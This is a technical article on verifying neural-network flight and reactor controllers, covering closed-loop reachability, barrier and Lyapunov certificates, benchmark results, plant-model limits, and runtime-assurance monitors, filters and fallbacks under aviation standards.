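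Proof-producing verifiers reduce the need to trust the tool. They output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, the certificate could list three pieces of the input range with one line of arithmetic for each:

- Up to *x* = −0.5, both units are off and the output is 0.
- From −0.5 to 0.5, the output is 0.5(*x* + 0.5), which is at most 0.5.
- From 0.5 upwards, the output is exactly 0.5.

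The checker confirms that the pieces cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the pieces. For a larger network, the certificate may contain many pieces, but each one is still simple to check. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory certificates a longer-term goal for the competition.

Certificates will matter more as AI writes more of the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in 2026 with no incorrect results. An assessor would struggle to review such a program line by line, but could check its certificates with a small program that people have examined in full.

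## What can be proved about the closed loop?

A proof about the network alone shows only the limits on the commands it can give. Safety depends on where those commands take the aircraft, and engineers often can't work that out from the limits.

Take a machine with one state *x*, its deviation from the set-point. Without control, the deviation grows by 10 percent at every step. A network supplies the command *u*:

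next *x* = 1.1*x* + *u*, with *u* = −0.6*x*

Suppose *x* starts between −1 and 1. A verifier that examines only the network proves that *u* stays between −0.6 and 0.6. If engineers then assume that any *u* in that range can occur with any *x*, their bound on the next deviation is 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7. After ten steps, the calculated range is about 200 times as wide as at the start.

But *u* is 0.6 only when *x* is −1, where it moves *x* toward 0. Substituting the formula for *u* makes the next *x* equal to 0.5*x*, so the true range shrinks to 0.5 after one step and to about 0.001 after ten.

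A trained network rarely follows such a simple formula, but a tool can approximate how its output depends on the state. Suppose bound propagation shows that *u* is always within 0.05 of −0.6*x*. If the deviation is at most *r*, the next one is at most 0.5*r* + 0.05, so this bound shrinks towards 0.1. Early methods often passed the network's bounds to a separate tool for the plant. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), these methods frequently overestimated the reachable states by a large margin.

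With two or more states, the shape of the set causes a further loss. Suppose each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, and the tool encloses the result in a new upright square. The new square is 1.4 times as wide as the old one. After eight steps, a full turn, it is 16 times as wide, although the true set hasn't grown. Modern tools reduce this loss by using slanted or curved shapes.

### Reachability over a finite time

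Reachability analysis calculates, for each time step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step as

next *x* = *x* + (*F*(*x*) + *B u*(*x*) + ε)δ

where *F* is the plant's own motion, *B* converts the network's command into motion, ε is any disturbance from a permitted set, and δ is the length of the step. Starting from a set of initial states *X*₀, the tool calculates *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on up to *X*_T. It then checks one or both of these conditions:

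- **Avoid:** *X*ₜ contains no unsafe state at any step *t* from 0 to *T*.
- **Reach:** every initial state leads into the goal set at some step up to *T*.

In the pitch hold, the unsafe states might be those where the nose is more than 2 degrees from the target pitch, and the goal set might be the states where it is within 0.2 degrees.

The calculated sets include every state the modelled system can reach, but may also include states it can't. If they contain no unsafe states, the modelled system can't reach one. If they do, the result is inconclusive, and the tool can divide the initial set and analyse each piece.

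The proof covers only *T* steps, unless *X*_T lies entirely inside *X*₀. In that case the same argument applies again every *T* steps, and the system stays safe indefinitely.

Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle". Their tool, CLIPPER, analyses the plant and the network in one calculation. It encloses each nonlinear function in the plant between two flat surfaces, much as verifiers enclose a rectified linear unit between two lines. Branch and bound can then split a range of states or fix a unit in the network, whichever tightens the result more. Other researchers work backwards from the unsafe or goal states to find the earlier states that lead there. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) explains that forward analysis dominates because existing backward methods scale poorly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying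 Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines both directions and reports better performance.

### What the tools can verify

The ARCH workshop compares tools for closed loops with neural controllers every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same computer.

| System | States | Controller network | Time covered | Result |
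|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | Four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | 4 | At most 1,000 units | 1 s | Two tools proved it, in 67 and 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 layers of 64 units | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 units | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 and 3,466 s |
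| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | At most 1,000 units | 10 s | One tool proved it for a smaller initial set, in 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 units | 40 s | Unsolved |
| Aeroplane | 12 | At most 1,000 units | 2 s | Three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 s |

The number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty. The docking spacecraft has a simple, linear plant model, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on its distance from the target, and the tools have failed to verify that requirement. One tool, JuliaReach, succeeded when the range of initial velocities was halved. The cart's controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds of motion spans 500 steps, and small overestimates at each step add up.

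Progress since 2025 has been mostly in speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the list of solved benchmarks has barely changed. The networks in these benchmarks are also far smaller than those that verifiers can handle on their own, some of which have millions of weights.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids following the states through time. Engineers instead look for a boundary around the initial states that the system can't cross. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, define it by a function *B* with three properties:

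1. *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. *B*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. ∇*B*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) < 0 wherever *B*(*x*) = 0.

Here *f*(*x*) is the closed loop's motion, including the network, and ∇*B* points in the direction in which *B* increases fastest. The third condition therefore means the motion at the boundary always points inwards. The states with *B* ≤ 0 form an invariant set, so the guarantee has no time limit. If the model moves in discrete steps, checking the boundary isn't enough, because a step could jump across it, so engineers have to check that every state inside the boundary leads to another state inside it.

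To find *B*, Tuncali and colleagues simulate the system, fit a quadratic function that decreases along the simulated paths, and use an SMT solver to search for a state where it doesn't decrease. If the solver finds one, they simulate from that state and fit again. If it finds none, they choose a level of the function that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, and use the solver to check the separation.

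In the example, a network with one hidden layer steered a car to follow a straight path at constant speed. The system had two states, the car's distance from the path and its heading error. The average run time ranged from 32 to 746 seconds for networks of 10 to 1,000 units. The 300-unit network took longest, while the 1,000-unit network took only 153 seconds.

### Boundaries with marked gaps

For a more realistic vehicle, a tool may not be able to certify any boundary completely. In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) therefore allow the third condition to fail on a small share ε of the boundary. They train one network to steer and another to represent *B*. They then divide the space around the boundary into cells and calculate whether the motion points inwards throughout each cell. They add states that violate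 the condition to the training data for *B*.

| Vehicle model | Variables in *B* | Cells | Retraining rounds | Boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tyre slip, 30 m/s | 3 | 742,500 | 50 | 99.05 percent |
| Tyre slip, 10 m/s | 2 | 22,500 | 440 | 86.4 percent |
| TORCS racing simulator, 20 m/s | 2 | 22,500 | 587 | 91.14 percent |

Each round took about a minute or less. Retraining mattered because more than half of the tyre-slip model's first boundary had failed the check.

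The percentages are shares of the boundary, so they can't be read as probabilities of safety. If the car tends to move towards a gap, it could regularly leave through it, even if the gap covers only 1 percent of the boundary.

Such a map is still close to what an approving authority needs when it asks for known failure regions. With a map built from tests, the authority has to guess what happens between the tested states, whereas an almost-barrier marks every part of the boundary that the tool could not certify, so its errors should mostly be false alarms. Qin and colleagues also work back from these gaps to find the states inside the boundary that could reach a gap within 50 time steps on the most sharply curving road. A monitor could use this list to alert a driver in time.

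Two shortcuts weaken the certified part of the map. Qin and colleagues estimate the vehicle's motion in each cell from samples and assume it changes little between them. For the two harder models, *B* includes only the distance and heading errors, and they take the other variables from the most similar recorded state. A car could therefore cross a certified stretch of the boundary if its speed or sideways slip differed from anything in the recordings. An authority would need proven limits on the vehicle's motion before it could treat the unmarked boundary as safe.

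### Lyapunov functions

A barrier keeps the aircraft within bounds but doesn't ensure that it settles. A Lyapunov function does. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a system whose next state is *g*(*x*) and whose set-point is *x*\*:

- *V*(*x*\*) = 0, and *V*(*x*) > 0 everywhere else.
- *V*(*g*(*x*)) < *V*(*x*) for every *x* other than *x*\*.

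*V* is like the height of a ball in a bowl, which falls at every step until the ball rests at the bottom. For the one-state machine, *V* = *x*² is enough, because *V* falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

To check the second condition, Li and colleagues combine the controller, the plant and *V* into one function, *V*(*x*) − *V*(*g*(*x*)), and use the verifier to determine whether its output is positive for every input in a box. Verifiers already check this kind of claim about the output range of a network alone.

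At the set-point, the difference is zero, so a verifier can't prove that it is positive there. Engineers allow a small tolerance, and the proof then shows only that the aircraft gets close to the set-point. They also have to restrict the starting states, because *V* can decrease throughout the box while the aircraft flies out of it. The guarantee covers only starting states with *V* ≤ *c*, where *c* is small enough that all such states lie inside the box.

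For the pitch hold, a Lyapunov function could rule out the sustained oscillation that an amplitude limit permits. It could also succeed where the small-gain condition fails, because it accounts for the direction of the network's output.

### Contraction

An aircraft spends much of its time following a set-point that moves. Contraction suits this case because it compares two motions of the same system and shows that they approach each other. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, use the condition

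*MJ* + *J*ᵀ*M* + *Ṁ* + 2*cM* ⪯ 0

throughout a region of states. *J* describes how a small change in the state alters the closed loop's motion, *M* defines how to measure distance at each state, *Ṁ* is the rate at which *M* changes along the motion, and ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The distance between the two motions then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−*ct*), as long as both motions and the shortest path between them stay inside the region.

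The dependence problem reappears in this formula because *M* and *J* occur more than once. *M* can be written as the product of a simpler matrix Θ and its transpose. In the paper's example with one state, calculating the left-hand side term by term gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which does not prove the condition. Rearranging the expression so that Θ multiplies the sum only once narrows the range to between −5 and 0, which proves it.

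The proof also requires checking a matrix whose entries are known only as ranges. For 10 states, trying every combination of extreme entries would take more than 10³⁰ checks. An earlier result reduces this to 2ⁿ checks for *n* states, or 1,024 for 10 states. The number still doubles with each added state, so 30 states would need about a billion.

Harapanahalli and colleagues applied the method to a quadrotor with 10 states, using one network for the controller and another for Θ, each with two layers of 32 units. The certified region includes roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. With *c* = 0.1, the distance to the intended path halves about every seven seconds.

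The researchers have not proved that the quadrotor stays in the region, and some simulated flights left it before returning. They defer that proof, and limits on the control inputs, to future work.

### Quadratic constraints on the activations

The methods so far calculate what the network does over each part of the state space. Another approach replaces each unit with a simple inequality that it always satisfies. If a rectified linear unit has input *h* and output *a*, then *a* is either 0 or *h*, so

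*a*(*h* − *a*) ≥ 0

Engineers then look for a function *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, positive everywhere except at zero, and non-negative weights λᵢ such that

*V*(next *x*) − ρ²*V*(*x*) + Σ λᵢ*a*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) ≤ 0

for some ρ below 1. The sum can't be negative for the real network, so *V* must shrink by a factor of at least ρ² at every step. If the plant is linear, finding *P* and the weights is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve without splitting the state space.

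The inequality on each unit also holds for any value of *a* between 0 and *h*, so the proof has to cover many controllers besides the real one. It may therefore fail even when the real one is stable.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) extends the method to networks whose units can feed into one another in loops. Its fully certified example has two hidden units and one state, which would grow by 20 percent per step without control. From a starting state *x*₀, the certificate bounds the total control cost at 1.30*x*₀², 21 percent above the exact cost of 1.07*x*₀². That overestimate is modest, but such a small system gives little indication of how the method would perform on an aircraft.

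### Training the network and its certificate together

A network that flies well can still be hard to verify. Li and colleagues describe two ways to take verification into account during training. In the first, a verifier searches for states that violate the certificate, and training continues with those states added, much as Tuncali and colleagues refine their barrier. In the second, training minimises a calculated bound on the worst violation anywhere in the region, instead of the violations at sampled points.

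Harapanahalli and colleagues use the second approach. They start with a region 1 percent as wide as the one they want and enlarge it whenever the training loss reaches zero. A loss of zero means the contraction condition holds throughout the current region, so training produces both the network and the proof.

ARCH-COMP's obstacle-avoidance benchmark compares two controllers of the same size, one trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

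Calafiore and El Ghaoui point out that their guarantee doesn't depend on the optimiser that produced the controller, because they run the final check on fixed weights. This could help applicants whose controllers come from reinforcement learning, though they would still have to justify the plant model.

### The plant model inside the proof

A closed-loop proof applies to the equations that represent the aircraft. The one-state machine shows how much can change when the real machine differs from those equations. The original proof guarantees that a deviation that starts within 1 stays within 1 and shrinks to zero.

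| Difference from the model | What happens |
|---|---|
| The deviation grows by 30 percent per step without control, instead of 10 | It still shrinks to zero, by 30 percent per step |
| The sensor is wrong by up to 0.1 | The deviation may stay as large as 0.12 |
| The command arrives one step late | A gust that moves the machine from 0 to 1 is followed by a deviation of 1.1, outside the proven range |
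| The command arrives two steps late | The machine oscillates, and the swings grow by about 0.4 percent per step |
| The actuator can supply at most 0.08 | Any deviation above 0.8 keeps growing |

Engineers can include these differences in the model. Suppose they allow growth of between 0 and 20 percent per step, a sensor error of up to 0.1, and a gust of up to 0.1 at every step. If the deviation is at most *r* at one step, it is at most 0.6*r* + 0.16 at the next, so the proof can guarantee only that the machine ends up within about 0.4 of the set-point. Delays add states, because the model has to store earlier readings. Each allowance makes the proof more realistic, but also weaker or harder to complete.

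Calafiore and El Ghaoui note that when an unstable plant has actuator limits, no proof can cover all states, so engineers must verify a limited region of starting states instead.

The ARCH-COMP results include two cases in which a small change to the model reverses the verification result. In one, three tools proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into its safe range on time, assuming that the controller takes a reading every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that responds continuously, and under that assumption the same network misses the deadline.

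The other case is a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot, who may choose among several accelerations. In one encounter, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and descends at 22.5 feet per second. The tools proved that the aircraft stays at least 100 feet away vertically if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but it comes too close if the pilot always picks the worst one. The pilot's behaviour is therefore part of the plant model, and an authority would have to decide which assumption about it is acceptable.

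Apart from such choices, the benchmarks include very little uncertainty after the start. Only one of the 12 has an outside disturbance (an acceleration error of at most 0.0001), and none has sensor noise.

If engineers learn the plant model from data, its mathematical properties can also mislead them. Drgoňa and colleagues describe training methods that force a learned model to be stable, for example by keeping its eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude. This makes predictions better behaved, but if the real aircraft is unstable in some condition, the model will not reproduce the instability. No verifier can establish that the ranges in a model are wide enough, so that evidence has to come from measurements, such as wind-tunnel and flight tests.

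### Compared with a real aircraft or reactor

The ARCH-COMP quadrotor has 12 states, enough to describe the position, orientation and motion of a rigid aircraft. But six of them start at exactly zero, so the proof covers only flights that begin level and without rotation. It covers five seconds, or 50 commands, whereas a controller that issues 50 commands a second would issue 15,000 during a five-minute approach.

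The "airplane" benchmark is even further from an airliner. Its mass, moments of inertia and gravity are set to 1, and the network commands forces and turning moments directly, so the model has no elevator and no explicit aerodynamics. A model of a real aircraft would include actuators, sensor filters, delays, the bending of the fuselage and wings, and aerodynamic forces that vary with speed, altitude and weight.

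A single control loop is a more realistic target. Describing an aircraft's pitch motion takes about four states, and an actuator, a filter, a short delay and an integral term might bring the total to ten. With a small residual policy, that loop is comparable in size to systems researchers have already certified. A barrier or Lyapunov function would suit it better than reachability, because the resulting proof has no time limit. Proofs at separate speeds and altitudes would not cover the changes between them, so the applicant would need one proof for the whole flight envelope, or overlapping proofs that also cover the transitions.

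Reactors present a similar choice. A standard simplified model of the chain reaction has seven states, and adding a few temperatures and a control rod again brings the total to about ten. Detailed models divide the coolant circuit into hundreds of cells, each with its own temperature, pressure and flow, which puts them far beyond current tools. The range of time scales adds to the difficulty, because power can change within seconds while xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up over hours. Engineers who used the simplified model would have to prove that its errors stay within a stated range, or support that range with plant data.

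Where a closed-loop proof is feasible, it could justify giving the network more authority. The earlier limit of 3 percent of elevator travel on a poorly damped aircraft assumes that the network always pushes at the worst moment. A proof could show that this network never does so, which would allow a wider limit. But the wider limit would protect less if the network's computer failed.

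## Can a monitor and a fallback replace proof about the network?

A closed-loop proof takes a lot of work before the aircraft flies, and engineers have to redo it whenever they retrain the network. Runtime assurance bases the safety argument on a monitor and a fallback instead. The network can stay unproven as long as the monitor detects danger in time and the fallback can always bring the aircraft back to safety.

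In the pitch hold, one cycle would go like this:

1. The network and the fallback (here the baseline controller) each compute an elevator command.
2. The monitor, a conventional program, calculates whether the fallback could still keep the nose within its limits after the network's command.
3. If it could, a switch sends the network's command to the elevator. Otherwise it sends the fallback's.
4. The monitor returns control to the network once the aircraft is well inside its limits.

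Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the aircraft model they rely on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that the mechanism doesn't depend on how the main controller works. The same argument could therefore cover a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which the draft aviation standard excludes.

### Acting while recovery is still possible

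The hardover tests for NASA's F-15 showed that a monitor that triggers only when the aircraft reaches its limit acts too late. The trigger point must allow for everything that happens between the first sign of danger and the end of the recovery.

Suppose a driverless vehicle approaches a wall at 20 m/s and the fallback is to brake.

| What uses up the distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Detection delay of 0.3 s | 6 |
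| Switching and building up brake force, 0.2 s | 4 |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 40 |
| Possible error in the measured distance | 2 |
| Total | 52 |

The network is still in control for the first half-second, so the calculation has to allow for the worst command the network could give. If that command accelerates the vehicle at 3 m/s², the total rises to about 59 metres. If a wet surface halves the braking, the original 52 metres becomes 92. Triggering early also makes the vehicle brake for obstacles that the network would have steered around.

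The actuator's limits matter as much as the delays. If *u* in the one-state machine (next *x* = 1.1*x* + *u*) can be at most 0.08 in either direction, the fallback can recover only from deviations below 0.8, even if nothing breaks until the deviation reaches 1. At *x* = 0.75 the machine is still recoverable, but a network command of +0.08 would take it to 0.905, and from there the deviation grows whatever the fallback does. The monitor must therefore either predict the effect of each command or switch to the fallback at about 0.65.

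Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, left out this prediction when they built such a switching system, usually called Simplex, for a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm. Their monitor combines the four measured states into one number, *x*ᵀ*Px*, and switches to the fallback when it reaches 1. Below 1, the state lies inside an ellipsoid from which the fallback should be able to recover. They skipped the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid seemed to be a cautious estimate, and the omission caused no trouble in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and found no state from which the fallback couldn't recover. They acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee and that designers should take the prediction into account.

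### Switching compared with filtering

A safety filter changes the network's command as little as possible, while a switch replaces it entirely. Suppose the one-state machine is at 0.75 and the network commands +0.05, which would take it to 0.875. A switch would apply the fallback's command, perhaps the full −0.08. A filter would apply −0.025, the closest command to the network's that keeps the next deviation at or below 0.8.

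This filter does nothing until the last moment. A control barrier function makes it intervene earlier and more gently. Let *h*(*x*) measure the remaining distance to the boundary, here 0.8 − *x* on the upper side. The filter requires

*h*(next *x*) ≥ (1 − γ)*h*(*x*)

With γ = 0.5, the machine may use up at most half of the remaining distance in one step. The filter can first intervene at a deviation of about 0.53, and at 0.75 it allows no command above −0.05. A barrier certificate shows that one specific controller never crosses a boundary, whereas this filter enforces the condition on every command from the network.

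The guarantee requires that, at every state inside the boundary, some permitted command satisfies the inequality. If a designer had overlooked the weak actuator and used *h* = 1 − *x*, no permitted command would satisfy the inequality for *x* above about 0.97. An aircraft has many states and limited control surfaces, so finding a valid *h* takes most of the effort.

Predictive safety filters do not need such a function for the whole region. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, start from a small set of states that a known controller already keeps safe. At each step, an optimiser looks for a plan that reaches this set within *N* steps and whose first command is as close as possible to the network's. If it finds no plan, the system follows the rest of the last plan it found and then switches to the known controller. Wabersich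 and Zeilinger prove that the system always stays within its constraints if the plant is linear apart from bounded disturbances and the sensors measure the full state.

A longer plan gives the network more freedom. If the known safe set of the one-state machine is every deviation up to 0.2, a 10-step plan can start from at most 0.57, and a 19-step plan from at most 0.70. A longer plan also needs more computation, and the optimiser has to finish on time at every step. For a simple loop, a switch would probably be easier to certify, because its monitor may need only a few lines of arithmetic. Filters are more attractive where an abrupt handover would itself be dangerous.

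### Filters that learn part of the dynamics

Both kinds of filter rely on a model of the machine, and wind or an unexpected load can make that model wrong. The filter can allow for the largest possible error, but then it keeps the machine unnecessarily far from its limits. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, instead train a network during operation to predict the missing part of the dynamics, so the filter has to allow only for the error in that prediction.

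Their proven limit on this error is

½(*L*ₜ*l*ₜ + *L*ₕ*l*ₕ) + (*L*ₕ + 2)*q*

where *L*ₜ and *L*ₕ are the sensitivities (Lipschitz constants) of the true and learned disturbances to changes in the state, *l*ₜ and *l*ₕ limit how fast the actual and predicted states change, and *q* is the error in the predicted state. The first term remains even if the prediction is perfect. If the disturbance varies sharply from place to place, *L*ₜ is large and the filter becomes very cautious however well the network has learned.

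Pan and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot whose intended path ran inside a spherical obstacle, so that the filter had to hold it outside. A good filter would let it stay close to the surface. With a disturbance that kept changing, the average distances over ten runs were as follows:

| Filter | Average distance from the obstacle |
|---|---|
| No learning, worst-case allowance | 1.59 m |
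| Online learning, approximate error limit | 0.36 m |
| Online learning, proven error limit | 2.62 m |

None of these three filters let the robot hit the obstacle. But with the proven limit, learning made the filter more cautious than it was without learning. The useful version estimates the disturbance from differences between successive measurements, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

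Even the proven guarantee is probabilistic, and in these simulations the researchers set the confidence level at 60 percent. They used 90 percent, with the approximate limit, when they flew a 38-gram quadrotor past obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. An approving authority would need a level far higher than either for an aircraft carrying people. An applicant would also have to justify a value for *L*ₜ from physics or measurements, because it is a property of the unknown disturbance.

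### The ASTM standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) is an industry standard for runtime assurance. Its committee wrote it for drones, but it may also apply to some aspects of crewed aircraft. In the standard, the network is a "complex function" and the fallback is a "recovery function". An input manager checks sensor data before the monitor and fallback use them.

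The standard separates the bounds that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Designers have to quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery. They also have to calculate the system's coverage,

*D* = (*D*_F1 ∪ *D*_F2 ∪ …) ∩ (*D*_M1 ∪ *D*_M2 ∪ …)

where each *D*_F is the set of conditions in which one fallback provably works, and each *D*_M the set in which one monitor does. For example, suppose a fallback needs at least 150 metres of height to recover, and the monitor relies on a radio altimeter that works up to 750 metres. The coverage is then 150 to 750 metres, and the network may not be used in the last part of a landing.

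F3269 leaves the assurance level of the monitor, switch and fallback to the safety assessment. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the working group, write in their paper *ASTM F3269* that these parts need the level that the network's function would otherwise have needed, just as a limiter does.

### The US military criteria

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines how a neural controller with a barrier-function filter could meet the US military's airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C. Those criteria implicitly assume that engineers can verify the controller directly. The paper replaces direct verification with three easier tasks: verifying a reduced set of properties for the network, a set for the filter and a reduced set for the aircraft.

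The researchers reviewed sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and judged that the usual methods would work for all but two of the relevant criteria. One requires evaluating whether the software contributes to hazards, and the other requires a plan for verifying every function of the integrated system. For these two, they wrote an assurance argument that needs 51 pieces of evidence. Much of it concerns the aircraft model, the derivation of the barrier functions, and delays in the control loop.

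This paper study usefully shows that an existing rulebook can accommodate the design, but no authority has approved an aircraft on the strength of it. Its argument on the hazard criterion covers only hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. For example, a filter that keeps two aircraft apart does not stop a network from wearing out the rudder by swinging it constantly. The researchers also ran out of time to analyse other important sections, including those on systems and control behaviour.

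### Flight evidence

The runtime assurance system with the best service record is the automatic ground-collision avoidance on US Air Force F-16 fighters, which guards against human error. ASTM uses it as an example of runtime assurance. The pilot is the unproven controller, and an autopilot takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* opens with an incident in which the system recovered an aircraft while the instructor was still shouting at the student to pull up.

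More recently, filters have flown on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test autonomous control. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a barrier-function filter blended the pilot's pitch-rate and roll-rate commands with those of a backup controller. It completed all 14 test points in a week of flights, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits. If each test point counts as an independent trial, 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in five, at 95 percent confidence. The flights are much better evidence that the filter's calculations can work on a real fighter than that they do so reliably.

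In these tests the commands came from a pilot, not a network. In principle this makes no difference to the filter, but a network may push against the limits far more often, or at frequencies no human could produce. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a filter over a neural controller in a simulation of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) analysed the hazards of flying a neural controller with such a filter in formation with another aircraft. The plan was to test collision avoidance and geofencing with both a scripted controller and the network, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

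NASA has flown small drones with a similar division. Ancel (2024) describes tests in which the assurance system ran independently of the unproven autopilot, estimated risk during flight, and started contingency actions automatically or through the pilot.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The monitors described so far check where the machine is going. Another kind checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, which could give an earlier warning. One simple detector measures how far an input *x* is from the average μ of the training data:

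*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Σ records how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. Suppose the aircraft usually flies faster at greater height, giving airspeed and altitude a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, *d*² is only 2.4. If airspeed is 1.5 standard deviations above average and altitude is 1.5 below, *d*² is 45, although separate range checks would treat the two cases alike.

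The designer still has to choose a threshold. If the data follow a bell curve, a threshold of 13.8 flags one ordinary reading in 1,000. At 50 readings a second, that is 180 false alarms an hour. Reducing them to one every 100 hours requires a threshold of about 33. The detector then flags a fast, low aircraft only once each variable is 1.3 standard deviations from average, instead of 0.8. Real flight data contain more extreme values than a bell curve, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher.

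Measured error rates for learned warnings are high. The activation patterns from the NASA and Boeing centreline-tracking study could give up to three false alarms in ten, and that figure doesn't measure how many bad estimates match none of the patterns. Pan and colleagues found that, with the approximate limit, 33 to 43 percent of the time the true disturbance fell outside the range that their online filter allowed for. This was close to the 40 percent implied by their chosen confidence level.

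Suppose a network receives a dangerous unfamiliar input once in 1,000 hours and the detector misses one in ten. Undetected cases then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. To meet the hazardous-class target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the detector could miss only one in 10,000, and demonstrating that by testing would take about 30,000 consecutive detections. The test inputs would also have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs the aircraft will encounter, which nobody can list beforehand.

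A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and misread one that looks just like its training data. Nesti and colleagues left detectors for unfamiliar inputs to future work and based their switching on the state of the machine. That seems the right priority. A detector can help by triggering the fallback early, but the safety argument should still hold if the detector doesn't trigger it.

### Sensors that the monitor can trust

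A monitor can't detect a network's mistakes if it gets its information from that network. For example, if a camera network misreads the pitch angle, a monitor that uses the same estimate will report no error.

This is easy to avoid for pitch control, because aircraft already carry certified attitude sensors, but much harder for a machine that has to recognise its surroundings. Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* that a conventional monitor for a driverless car can't be simple enough to verify, reliable at preventing collisions and free of needless interventions all at once. In snow, a simple monitor that brakes for a few nearby laser reflections will brake for snowflakes, and one that waits for many reflections may miss a motorcycle. A monitor that could tell snowflakes from a motorcycle would need sophisticated perception, which is hard to verify.

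Their solution is to let the complex software select the evidence. It gives the monitor a set of laser readings that together show the road ahead is clear. The sensor digitally signs the readings so that the software can't alter them. The monitor only has to check that the readings are genuine and dense enough, though the sensors still have to work.

### A fallback for every state, without constant switching

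Nagarajan and colleagues require the fallback to work safely in all the conditions in which the network operates, although it may perform less well. A reactor can often shut down, and Nesti and colleagues' second machine, a small wheeled rover, can stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be able to recover from any speed, attitude and height at which the monitor might hand over. This requirement may rule out the manoeuvres the network was wanted for. If a network can fly at an angle that would stall the aircraft under the baseline controller, the monitor has to keep the aircraft away from that angle.

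Frequent switching can be dangerous even when both controllers are stable. Consider a machine with two states, *a* and *b*:

- Under the network, next *a* = 0.5*a* + 2*b* and next *b* = 0.5*b*.
- Under the fallback, next *a* = 0.5*a* and next *b* = 2*a* + 0.5*b*.

Either controller alone eventually brings both states to zero. But if the system switches controllers at every step, the motion grows about 4.5-fold every two steps.

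Designers usually prevent this by making it harder to return to the network than to leave it. The pendulum's monitor switches to the fallback when its index reaches 1 and returns to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. Because the index is quadratic, the pendulum's state must come back to within about a third of the distance from the centre to the boundary.

In He and Schumann's runway-tracking system, the monitor also chooses between two networks. Their example rule switches to the second network only if image quality has been poor for 10 seconds and the second network has been inactive for 20 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would cover 50 metres in those 10 seconds. That delay may be acceptable when the switch is meant to improve performance, but a handover meant to prevent an accident can't wait that long.

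A single switch can also cause a jolt. If the network's correction is +2.5 degrees and the fallback's is −2.5, the elevator command jumps by 5 degrees. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful transients of this kind, but He and Schumann leave them to future work. Fading from one command to the other would help, but it takes time that the recovery may need.

### Isolating the network's software

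A monitor and a fallback don't help if the network's software can crash the monitor, overwrite its memory or slow it down. Neural networks often run on large general-purpose operating systems such as Linux, with many outside libraries that weren't developed to aviation standards.

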